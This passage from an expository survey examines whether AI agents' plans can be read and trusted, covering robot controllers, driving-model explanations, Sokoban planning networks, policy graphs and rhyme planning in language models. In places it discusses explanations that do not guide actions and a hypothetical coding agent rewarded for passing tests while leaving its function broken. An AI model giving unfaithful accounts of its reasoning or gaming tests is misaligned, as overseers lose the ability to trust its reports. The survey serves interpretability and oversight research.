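But π0.7 can act without a subtask, because its developers randomly left out parts of the input during training. The planner and the image generator also run separately from the controller, which uses their latest output. So, like the sleep coach's Talker, the controller can act on an old subtask while the planner writes a new one. An inspector needs a log of which subtask and image, if any, the controller had when it generated each movement.

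### Alternating between text and movement

One model can also do both jobs, alternating between writing short pieces of text and moving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that does this under a separate planner. In one example, a user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA then writes itself a shorter step, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes a single motion, such as moving the gripper to the left.

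An inspector can follow this text upwards, much as with the delivery robot's intention stack. The gripper moves left to reach the jacket, and the jacket goes into the suitcase because the planner's records contain a forecast of rain. The VLA's text may not mention that forecast.

Google reports that the written steps improve the robot's progress on longer tasks and let people predict what it will do next. The evidence that people can predict its actions is qualitative, and better performance does not show that the written steps reflect how the robot chooses its actions.

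The planner also has to judge when a step is finished. Google introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced its successor that November. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the July version's planner, ER 2, can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one. When ER 2 had to place a task's progress in one of five bands (0–20% complete, 20–40% and so on), it was right 57.4% of the time, so a planner like this can have a readable record of its progress that is often wrong. It was more accurate, at 91.3%, in identifying the moment when an action should end.

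For some models, the text is optional. *DM0* (2026) describes one that can generate movements directly or write out its reasoning first. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes another that can skip its reasoning to save time. A robot may therefore behave normally without producing any new text for an inspector to read.

### Passing a vector

The humanoid robot company Figure introduced Helix 02 in early 2026. *Introducing Helix 02* calls the planner System 2 and the controller System 1. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes System 1 a series of "semantic latents" (vectors of numbers). System 1 turns these into target positions for the joints 200 times a second. Below it, System 0 keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

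In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher, performing 61 actions in four minutes. Figure describes System 2's goals with sentences such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", but it does not describe any text passing between System 2 and System 1. An inspector who looked at what passes between them would find numbers and would need a probe to extract a goal from them. The original Helix did have one readable output. Figure's *Helix* explains that System 1 estimated what percentage of the task was complete. An inspector could use this to see the robot's own estimate of its progress, but not to identify the task.

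System 0, a neural network, has made the lowest level harder to read as well. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten C++ code.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 has a similar connection. *PhysBrain* (2025) describes a robot model based on GR00T N1.5's design, in which the controller directly uses the activations of a vision-language model. Because the planner doesn't have to produce text, it saves time and can pass on spatial detail that a sentence would lose.

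### How an action can bypass the text

Even when the planner does write a sentence, the movement need not depend on it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that writes before it acts with this formula:

```
π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)
```

Given an observation o, the robot first writes a text z with probability π(z | o). It then chooses an action a with probability π(a | z, o), which can depend on both the text and the observation. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) gives essentially the same formula for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence.

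Suppose the delivery robot sees two parcels. It writes "pick up the left parcel" with probability 0.9 and "pick up the right parcel" with probability 0.1. Suppose also that it reaches left with probability 0.8 whichever sentence it has written:

```
writes "left",  reaches left:    0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
writes "right", reaches right:   0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
text and movement agree:                     0.74
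```

The robot's text matches its movement 74% of the time but doesn't influence it. Both come from the same camera image, in which the left parcel might be closer or better lit. Even if the robot always wrote "left" and always reached left, the text might have no effect on the arm. To find out whether it does, an inspector would have to replace "left" with "right" in the text and watch the arm.

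Developers can't simply hide the image from the controller, because a command like "Pick up the left parcel" doesn't include the coordinates needed to position the gripper. At best, the text determines which parcel the robot takes and the image supplies the details.

Information can often also reach the controller without passing through the subtask sentence. In π0.7, the controller receives information from all the activations of the larger language-and-vision part of the model, and these can contain things that never appear in the sentence. Two runs with identical sentences may therefore give the controller different information about what to do.

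### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied robots that wrote excellent plans. They trained Physical Intelligence's π0 on demonstrations of household tasks in the LIBERO simulator, after Gemini had labelled the demonstrations with text. At each planning stage, the resulting model listed all the steps, the completed steps and the next step. It chose when to stop moving and update this record.

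On tasks like those in its training data, the model's text was 100% accurate. Most failures came from the robot's movements. In one case, the text correctly named a can of soup as the next object, but the robot picked up the cream cheese. An inspector who relied on the plan would have wrongly concluded that the robot was picking up the soup.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, needs no further training. Each time the model has written its next step, SEAL does the following:

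1. It has the model generate ten different sequences of movements for that step. Each sequence continues until the model would stop to write again.
2. It runs every sequence in its own copy of the simulator. This has to happen while the model is generating the sequence, because each movement depends on what the robot would see after the previous one.
3. It gives a vision-language model, GPT-4o, an image from the start of the task, the simulated final image and the written step. GPT-4o answers whether the outcome fulfils the step.
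4. It executes the first sequence that passes, without waiting for the others.

If each of the ten sequences had an independent 40% chance of fulfilling the step, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. With a 2% chance for each, that figure would be 18%. SEAL can only select from the movements the underlying model produces, so it depends heavily on that model's quality.

SEAL succeeded on 94–97% of runs of familiar tasks, and Wu and colleagues attributed an 8% improvement to checking the movements. They also tested new combinations of familiar skills. For example, a model that had learned to put A and B in a basket, and separately to put C in it, had to put in A and C. SEAL did up to 15% better than the alternatives on these combinations. Every method did much worse when the camera position and background changed. SEAL's success rate fell to 45%, still more than 17% better than the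 next best method.

Wu and colleagues describe the original problem as a lack of faithfulness, but they measure whether the movement achieves what the plan describes. This is closer to plan adherence than to faithfulness in the sense used for reasoning text. SEAL gives the text some control, since GPT-4o would accept a different movement if the sentence were different. That control comes from outside the model, much as it did when Oota and colleagues used a separate program to enforce a software agent's plan.

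All these results come from a simulator that could predict the outcome of each movement almost perfectly. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, and errors in either could lead the robot to choose a bad movement. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when judging fine contact between the gripper and an object or when something blocks the view.

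SEAL's choice of images creates another gap. SEAL checks whether the robot achieved its written subgoal, and it takes into account how the robot did so only if that leaves a visible trace in the last image. A delivery robot that grips its box hard enough to dent it could still pass if the final image shows the right parcel and hides the dent.

### Explanations from a driving model

For a self-driving car, how it moves is most of what matters. Foutter and colleagues began with two versions of Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write an explanation and then predict the car's path. One version had learned only from annotated examples, while the other had been trained further with reinforcement learning, which improved its driving. If the explanation guides the path, we might expect the explanations to improve along with the driving.

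An annotator compared the two versions' explanations of the same 200 scenes, judging whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version's path was closer to the correct one. The later version's sideways positioning improved most reliably when its explanation was better. But it often improved when both explanations were equally bad, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier version's explanation. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between explanations and positioning weak and inconclusive.

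The comparison doesn't prove that the model bypasses its text, because training could have made the model better at carrying out the same explanation. A learner driver can have the same thought, "keep to the lane", before and after a month of lessons, but will keep to it better afterward. The 200 scenes also fell into six groups, so some groups must have been small.

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own model to write its reasoning in three parts before giving 24 points along the car's path for the next six seconds. The parts are a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre, and a decision chosen from a fixed list. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. These are the five checks they apply, with what each would require in that case:

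| Check | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description mentions the tree and the clear lane beside it |
| Scene description and justification | The blocked lane and the clear one support the reason for moving over |
| Justification and decision | The chosen decision is a lane change |
| Decision and path | The points lead into the other lane |
| Justification and path | The path does what the justification describes, for example by slowing down first |

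The last check catches a path that fits the short label but contradicts the fuller explanation. A response is consistent overall only if it passes all five checks.

To apply the checks at scale, Foutter and colleagues trained a critic named *Pinocchio* to reproduce labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model. The training set had 40,000 responses, some with deliberate contradictions. On 100 test cases, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, was 0.87 overall. It was lowest, at 0.78, for judging whether the scene supported the justification.

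The researchers used the critic in a second round of training. The driving model earned more reward for a path close to the expert driver's, for keeping to the required format, and for reasoning that Pinocchio rated as consistent. The consistency reward is the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's confidence in each of five checks. If every confidence is 0.9, the total is about −0.53. If one drops to 0.1, the total falls to about −2.72, so a single contradiction greatly reduces the reward.

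On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country that the training data did not cover, the results were:

| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks | Decision matched path | Justification matched path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Plus reward for resembling expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
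| Plus reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Training with Pinocchio made the model considerably more consistent than training for accurate paths alone, but its path error was about 4% higher. Nearly four in ten responses still contained at least one contradiction. The reward for resembling expert reasoning did better than Pinocchio on the two checks that involve the scene description, where Pinocchio's scoring is weakest.

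Gemini both produced the critic's training labels and scored the final results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts. Davies and Bearman's warning about penalising reasoning text also applies here. A model that writes "slow down" and then speeds up can earn the reward either by braking or by writing something else.

For a harder test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded with a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. In one scene with a cyclist, the model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield,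 but steered without braking.

### Why passing every check is not enough

The checks can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. Foutter and colleagues prove that every response from a strictly faithful model would pass the checks if a perfect judge applied them. They define a strictly faithful model as one where each part of the reasoning comes only from the part before it, and the path comes only from the final decision.

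The converse fails for the same reason as with the two parcels. All five checks could pass even if the controller doesn't use the text. The controller could detect the fallen tree and steer into the next lane on its own, while the part that writes the text detects the same tree and produces an accurate description, a sensible justification and the decision to change lanes.

The hazard test doesn't rule this out either, because adding a cyclist changes the observation, which can affect the text and the path separately. A more direct test would keep the image the same and replace the decision "keep to the lane" with "turn right". In a strictly faithful model, the path would then turn right. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical to optimise directly, so they trained on consistency.

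Their strict definition is also too demanding if taken literally. The phrase "keep to the lane" doesn't describe the curve of the road, so a car has to steer partly by camera. An inspector could reasonably accept a car that uses its text to choose a manoeuvre and its camera to steer, but the five checks don't distinguish that car from one that ignores its text.

All of Foutter and colleagues' tests also compare a predicted path with a recording or a still scene. The car never drives the path or reacts to the result, so the tests don't show whether its explanations would stay consistent as small errors built up.

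### Planning in vectors that a decoder can describe

A written plan takes time to generate whether or not the robot uses it, so developers have a strong reason to drop the text. An earlier model, ThinkAct, wrote about 250 tokens of reasoning before acting. Huang and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of written reasoning in Fast-ThinkAct, which produces six vectors instead.

The student model learned to do this from a teacher model that reasons in text. For each task, the teacher wrote several chains of reasoning, and the training program selected those with the highest and lowest rewards. The student then produced its six vectors for a small language model, the *verbalizer*, to translate into text. Training adjusted the student so that the verbalizer was more likely to translate the vectors into the teacher's best reasoning and less likely to translate them into the worst. Training also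 made the student's internal plan for the movement resemble the teacher's.

Fast-ThinkAct cut the delay by up to 89.3% compared with a version of ThinkAct more than twice its size. It was also seven times as fast as the version of the same size, a reduction of about 86%. It did slightly better than ThinkAct on simulated two-armed tasks, succeeding 65.7% of the time in the easy setting and 26.4% in the hard one, compared with 62.4% and 24.7%. The link to language also seems to have helped the student reason. Without the verbalizer's part of the training, its average score on three tests of reasoning about physical tasks fell from 52.8 to 48.5.

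An inspector loses the original text and depends on a decoder, the verbalizer, to replace it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's descriptions are sometimes plausible but inaccurate. They add that these errors don't harm the robot's actions, because the controller never uses the verbalizer's output. But this is a serious drawback for an inspector, because editing the verbalizer's sentence to test it would have no effect on the robot, which can run with the verbalizer switched off. In a robot that writes a subtask, by contrast, an inspector can edit the sentence and see whether the arm responds.

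Another reason for caution is that the verbalizer learned from examples of the teacher's most successful reasoning, so it may tend to produce sensible explanations even when the vectors contain a poor plan. If the delivery robot were about to crush a box, the verbalizer might still describe a careful grasp.

Fast-ThinkAct also has a readable output closer to the movement. After the six vectors, the model predicts five points along the gripper's path, which an inspector can draw on the camera image. The activations for these points guide the controller, so a line through a neighbouring parcel would be more useful evidence than a reassuring sentence from the verbalizer. Because the controller also receives the robot's current state, an inspector would still have to change the planned path and see whether the arm follows the new one.

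## Policies trained without a plan store

The agents described so far all have a place to store a plan, even if it holds only six vectors. Many policies trained with reinforcement learning have no such place. An inspector can still examine their training, the numbers inside their networks and their behaviour.

### Intending without planning

Ashton and Franklin concentrate on training. They argue that a model-free agent, which learns by trial and error without a model of the world, can still act intentionally. They take their definition from R. A. Duff (1990), a philosopher of criminal law. On this definition, an agent performs an action with the intention of bringing about X if three things are true:

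1. The agent wants X.
2. It believes that the action might bring about X.
3. It acts because of that belief.

This account of intention doesn't require the agent to plan. If the reward favours X over other outcomes, Ashton and Franklin find it plausible to say that the agent wants X. If one action led to X more often than the alternatives, training made that action more likely. The trained agent then chooses the action because of that experience, and the experience takes the place of a belief that the action leads to X. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch the word "belief", since a model-free agent can't work out whether X is possible from its current state.

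Duff also offers a test of failure, which may suit these agents better. An agent intends the effects whose absence would make the action a failure by the agent's own standards. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current state on. Ashton and Franklin suggest using it to test for something like disappointment. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when it puts the parcel down at the wrong house, but stays at 0.9 when it drives over a flower bed. By this test, the robot intended to reach the right house, and the damage to the flowers was a side effect.

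If the invented coding agent's training rewarded every run in which the tests passed, a run that passed them but left the invoice function broken would still have earned the full reward. On this account, the agent intended to make the test pass, not to repair the function, regardless of what its plan file contained.

Ashton and Franklin extend intention to the means that an end requires. A recommender system with a reward for user engagement might intend to change its users' preferences, if it can't get the engagement otherwise. Someone has to work out which outcomes are necessary means and which are side effects, and a model-free agent can't do that analysis itself. An observer therefore needs a model of the world. (A safety shield, which blocks unsafe actions, often contains one.)

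The observer also needs the environment the agent learned in. Ashton and Franklin borrow an example from Herbert Simon about a person explaining how she solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs. She can't explain her solution without the puzzle or a mental model of it. They conclude that a model-free agent can perhaps be intentional only when we consider it with its training environment.

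### Why this intention is attributed

Suppose one company rewards its robot whenever a parcel reaches the right house, and another rewards an identical robot whenever a customer signs for a parcel. If customers in training sign every time a parcel reaches the right house and at no other time, the two robots receive the same rewards and can end up with the same weights. Ashton and Franklin's account seems to imply that the first robot intends to deliver parcels and the second intends to collect signatures, even though an inspector would find no difference between them.

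An explicit intention is a stored representation, so two agents with different explicit intentions must differ internally. The intention in Ashton and Franklin's argument is therefore an attributed one. The reward gives the observer better grounds for attributing it than behaviour alone, because it shows what training favoured. But the reward is an imperfect guide to what an agent learned, as with the language model that kept picking up useless keys.

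The value function is closer to an explicit goal, since it is part of the trained system and an inspector can run it. But it returns a single number for a whole situation, without identifying which outcome matters. To find that outcome, the inspector would have to try many situations and see which differences lower the number. Many systems also use the value function only to guide training, so the deployed policy can choose actions without it.

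### A network that plans in Sokoban

A large neural network can do a lot of computation between an observation and an action, so a trained policy need not be a lookup table. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that one network had learned to use this computation for planning.

The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid. In Bush and colleagues' version, the player has to get four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

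The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC agents play Sokoban better than MuZero, a program that searches with a learned model. They also solve more levels when they get extra time before moving. This behaviour looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board. For every square, a layer stores 32 numbers. It updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network goes through all three layers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each pass a *tick*. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a plan could persist there, although nobody designed it to hold one.

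Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might represent a plan as two facts about each square:

- *Agent approach direction*: will the agent step onto this square later and, if so, from which direction will it come next time?
- *Box push direction*: will the agent push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction will the next one go?

The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. Since the answers depend on what the agent does later, the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions. They trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

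The main probe for each question had just 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer. A probe that small, with no input from other squares, can't compute a route to a target by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the raw board instead of the network's memory. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped very little, so the network seems to store the information for each square at that square.

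### Watching the plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at once. They compare this to *bidirectional* search, which works from both ends, but they base the comparison on examples they inspected, not on a measurement.

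In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor to a target in the middle. That route would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. This is some evidence that the network evaluates its plans as well as forming them.

In another test, the agent had to stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During this time, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent later did. Among versions of the network saved during training, those with more readable plans also gained more from extra thinking time.

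The decoded plans often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow. Plans for the boxes have fewer mistakes than plans for the agent's own steps, and the network corrects most mistakes later. An inspector who reads the memory too early may therefore see a route the agent is about to abandon.

### Changing the plan

To find out whether these representations control the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by adding to the memory the vectors that their probes had learned:

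```
new memory at a square = old memory at that square + vector for the chosen answer
```

The researchers tested the agent on 200 levels with a short and a long path to the area with the boxes, and on another 200 with a short and a long route along which to push a box. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random probe vectors of similar size.

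| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked by chance, and their success rates varied widely between sets. But the probe vectors did better in every comparison, especially in the last layer. In the published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the agent did what the new plan described. This suggests that the plan guides the agent.

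The researchers added the "never" vectors again at every step, so the results show that the agent follows a plan that someone keeps in place, but not that a single edit would last. The network still sees the board, and could presumably find the short route again if the vectors were not re-added.

### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network constructs its plan. They trained their own network of the same design on slightly larger boards. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square, so the three layers have 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and classed 59 as *path channels*. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that the agent will push a box right from that square. An inspector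 can read these channels without a probe.

The network stores moves that are due soon in short-term path channels and later moves in long-term ones. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel holds the "down" move while the first box passes, and then the move transfers to a short-term channel. This is a stored plan in the full sense, because the network keeps a future step until it is due.

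To test whether the agent needs this stored information, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute the channels' values from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

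The network builds a route roughly like this:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights, the *plan extension kernels*, extend each marked route by a square at a time. They work forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for another one.
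4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get it to solve a 40 by 40 level, by strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately. The account is still partial, and 21 channels have no clear meaning.

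They describe earlier probes as finding a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In a test of whether edits could change the agent's next action, editing the channels for its own movement worked 53.2% of the time, while editing with the probe worked 20.7% of the time. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Their description therefore seems too strong for the box probes, and Bush and colleagues' interventions had already changed whole solutions. A fairer conclusion is that a probe can pick up a causal representation along with information the agent doesn't use.

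The plan leaves out at least one of the agent's preferences, the one for short routes. The network lost 0.1 of reward for every step in training, but its path channels don't represent the length of each route. It usually picks the shorter route because a short route takes fewer ticks to connect a box with a target. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An inspector could read every arrow correctly and find no preference for short routes, just as no aircraft agent in OASIS had an intention to save fuel. Someone who inferred the agent's goals from its reward, as Ashton and Franklin propose, would expect it to prefer short routes, but the network represents that preference only indirectly.

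### What made the plan readable

Decoding a plan from a network's activations shows only that the information is present. For the DRC network, researchers have also shown that editing the plan changes the agent's behaviour to match and that erasing it harms the agent's play, and they have identified the weights that create and revise it. Arghal and colleagues decoded moves from a language model but could not establish that the model used them.

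Sokoban made plans unusually easy to find inside the network. The agent sees the whole board, each move has a predictable result, and what happens at a square depends on the squares next to it. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for a fact about a particular square. They also knew what a plan had to contain, since every solution consists of pushing boxes to targets. A coding agent's plan to repair a function has no obvious location, and an inspector can't easily list all the forms it might take.

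Even in Sokoban, choosing what to look for takes some skill. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of AI research agents a trained network and asked them whether it forms plans and how those plans guide it. Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did best at probing, had more trouble with interventions and missed the bidirectional search. Two rival systems recovered 6–19% of the findings, apparently in part because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. Chung is also an author of the original study, and although the agents had no web access, their models may have seen that study in training.

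Evidence from other settings is thinner. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and they report preliminary results from a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model trained on sequences of observations and actions, and probes trained to find the current subgoal in the model's activations. After adding a controller, the researchers could send a simulated ant towards a blue target from different situations by switching on a single code. People can therefore steer the model by subgoal, but the code belongs to the added controller, so it isn't a plan that the model had stored.

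### Scoring an intention from behaviour

*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for inspecting an agent without access to its network, using only observations of the agent and its surroundings. The inspector describes each state with a few simple facts, such as what the agent is holding, and counts which actions the agent takes there and which states follow. These counts give the probability of each action and each next state. The result is a *policy graph*, whose nodes are states and whose connections carry these probabilities.

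The inspector then proposes a desire, meaning an action that the agent might want to perform in certain states. For the delivery robot, this could be putting down the parcel at house 12. The intention score I(s) is the probability that the agent will eventually do this from state s. For any state in which it can't do so immediately, the score is an average over what may happen next:

```
I(s) = sum over actions a and next states s′ of  π(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s) × I(s′)
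```

Suppose the robot starts at the depot gate, A. It goes to the main road, B, with probability 0.8 and to a side street, C, with probability 0.2. From B it delivers the parcel with probability 0.9, and from C with probability 0.1:

```
I(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74
```

Readers can then use the graph to answer simple questions about purpose. If someone asks why the robot went from A to B, the answer is that this raised its chance of delivering the parcel from 0.74 to 0.9. Going to C would have lowered that chance to 0.1, so delivering the parcel would not explain a move to C.

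The inspector also has to decide how high a score must be before it counts as an intention. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this the *commitment threshold*. Suppose half of the observations show the robot at A, 40% at B and 10% at C:

| Threshold | States with an intention | Share of observations explained | How often the robot fulfils the intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B and C | 100% | 74% |
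| 0.5 | A and B | 90% | 81% |
| 0.8 | B only | 40% | 90% |

A low threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations turn out wrong.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game about cooking and serving soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes. In one state, an agent stood at a finished pot with an empty dish, but its score for serving the soup was only 0.505 because it often left the serving to its partner, which might have been fetching a dish of its own. In another kitchen, an agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions because its partner blocked it. The method attributed no intention to the agent while it waited, although we would normally say that a cook waiting for ingredients still intends to cook.

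Montese (2026) explains in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that this problem arises because the score combines how strongly the agent's choices favour an outcome with how easy the outcome is to achieve. She is developing a second measure, *potential intention*, which is the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to bring about that outcome. If the delivery robot could always choose the main road, its potential intention at A would be at least 0.9, and its actual score of 0.74 would mean that it sometimes chooses badly. But if roadworks divert the robot into the side street a fifth of the time, 0.74 might be the best it can do.

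### High scores without plans

A high score doesn't show that the agent has a plan. A robot that moves at random in a closed corridor with one exit will eventually leave by that exit, so its score for leaving is close to 1. A BDI agent, a lookup table and a planning network would all have the same graph if they behaved the same way. The inspector builds the graph from observed behavior, so its nodes don't have to correspond to anything the agent stores.

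The method can also hide a plan, because it assumes that the agent's next action depends only on its current state as the inspector has described it. Suppose the robot makes a new plan each morning, and the plan sends it left at a certain junction on half the days and right on the others. If the inspector's description of the junction doesn't include the plan, the graph gives the left turn a probability of 0.5 every day. An inspector who could read the plan would know which way the robot would turn.

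The inspector also has to guess the goal before the method can score it. Montese and her colleagues have applied policy graphs to real driving data, with desires such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. This worked because people already know what drivers should do. The score also can't separate a goal from its side effects. For the man at the pump, a proposed desire to "poison the household" would score about as high as one to fill the tank.

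Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) suggest in a longer paper, *Intention-aware policy graphs*, that inspectors look for new desires in the parts of the graph where the agent has no apparent intention. This helps when a missing goal leaves some behaviour unexplained. But if the delivery robot also photographs the front door at every delivery, and visits no other doors, the delivery goal already explains its route. The graph will show no sign of a second goal unless the inspector thinks to record when the camera is on.

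## Plans in the activations of language models

A language model's activations aren't laid out like a game board, so researchers have fewer clues to where a plan might be than they had with the Sokoban network. The model also writes one token at a time, and much of its training scores only its prediction of the next token, so we might not expect it to represent anything further ahead.

A language model can store information for later. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces new activations at that token's position. *Attention*, the part of the network that moves information between positions, lets the model use those activations when it processes later tokens. If the model works something out at a line break, the result stays available for every word it writes afterwards. Next-token training can encourage this, because it strengthens activations at the line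 break that help the model predict a word eight tokens later.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. In the first line, a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing words that made sense and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

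To find out, they trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million *features*. A feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a particular word. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The model therefore had two candidate endings before it wrote the first word of the line.

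These features also influenced what the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with "like" was gone too, so the planned ending had also shaped the middle of the line. In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

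The model usually followed the edited plan, which is good evidence that the planned word guides the line. It's much harder to show that a model has no plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

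### Testing more models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore used a simpler method to test 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning into *forward planning*, in which the model creates a representation of a later word, and *backward planning*, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it.

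To test forward planning, they averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines with the same rhyme and compared the averages for two rhymes:

```
steering vector = 1.5 × ( average for lines that rhyme with "pain"
                          − average for lines that rhyme with "sick" )
```

They added this vector at a single token of a line that rhymed with "sick" and checked whether the model's next line rhymed with "pain". In most models, it did so about as often as the model normally produced any rhyme.

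To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each model's second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill in the gap. If the line had been leading up to a particular rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme again more often than by chance, and all the models did. Steering also changed the middle of lines. After a first line about a bird's wing, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

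Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even those with only a billion parameters. But they often got their results by steering at the last word of the first line, which is almost like replacing that word. A model can refer back to that word, such as "wing", while it writes the next line, so it may choose words that suit the rhyme without having selected an ending in advance.

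The position of an intervention can also make a result look more like planning than it is. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used transcoders on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from almost zero to 0.457, but only when it was added at the last token of the prompt. The prompt stopped just before the rhyme, so the feature changed the very next word, which doesn't require planning ahead. In a revision of July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

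### Information that a probe finds and the model ignores

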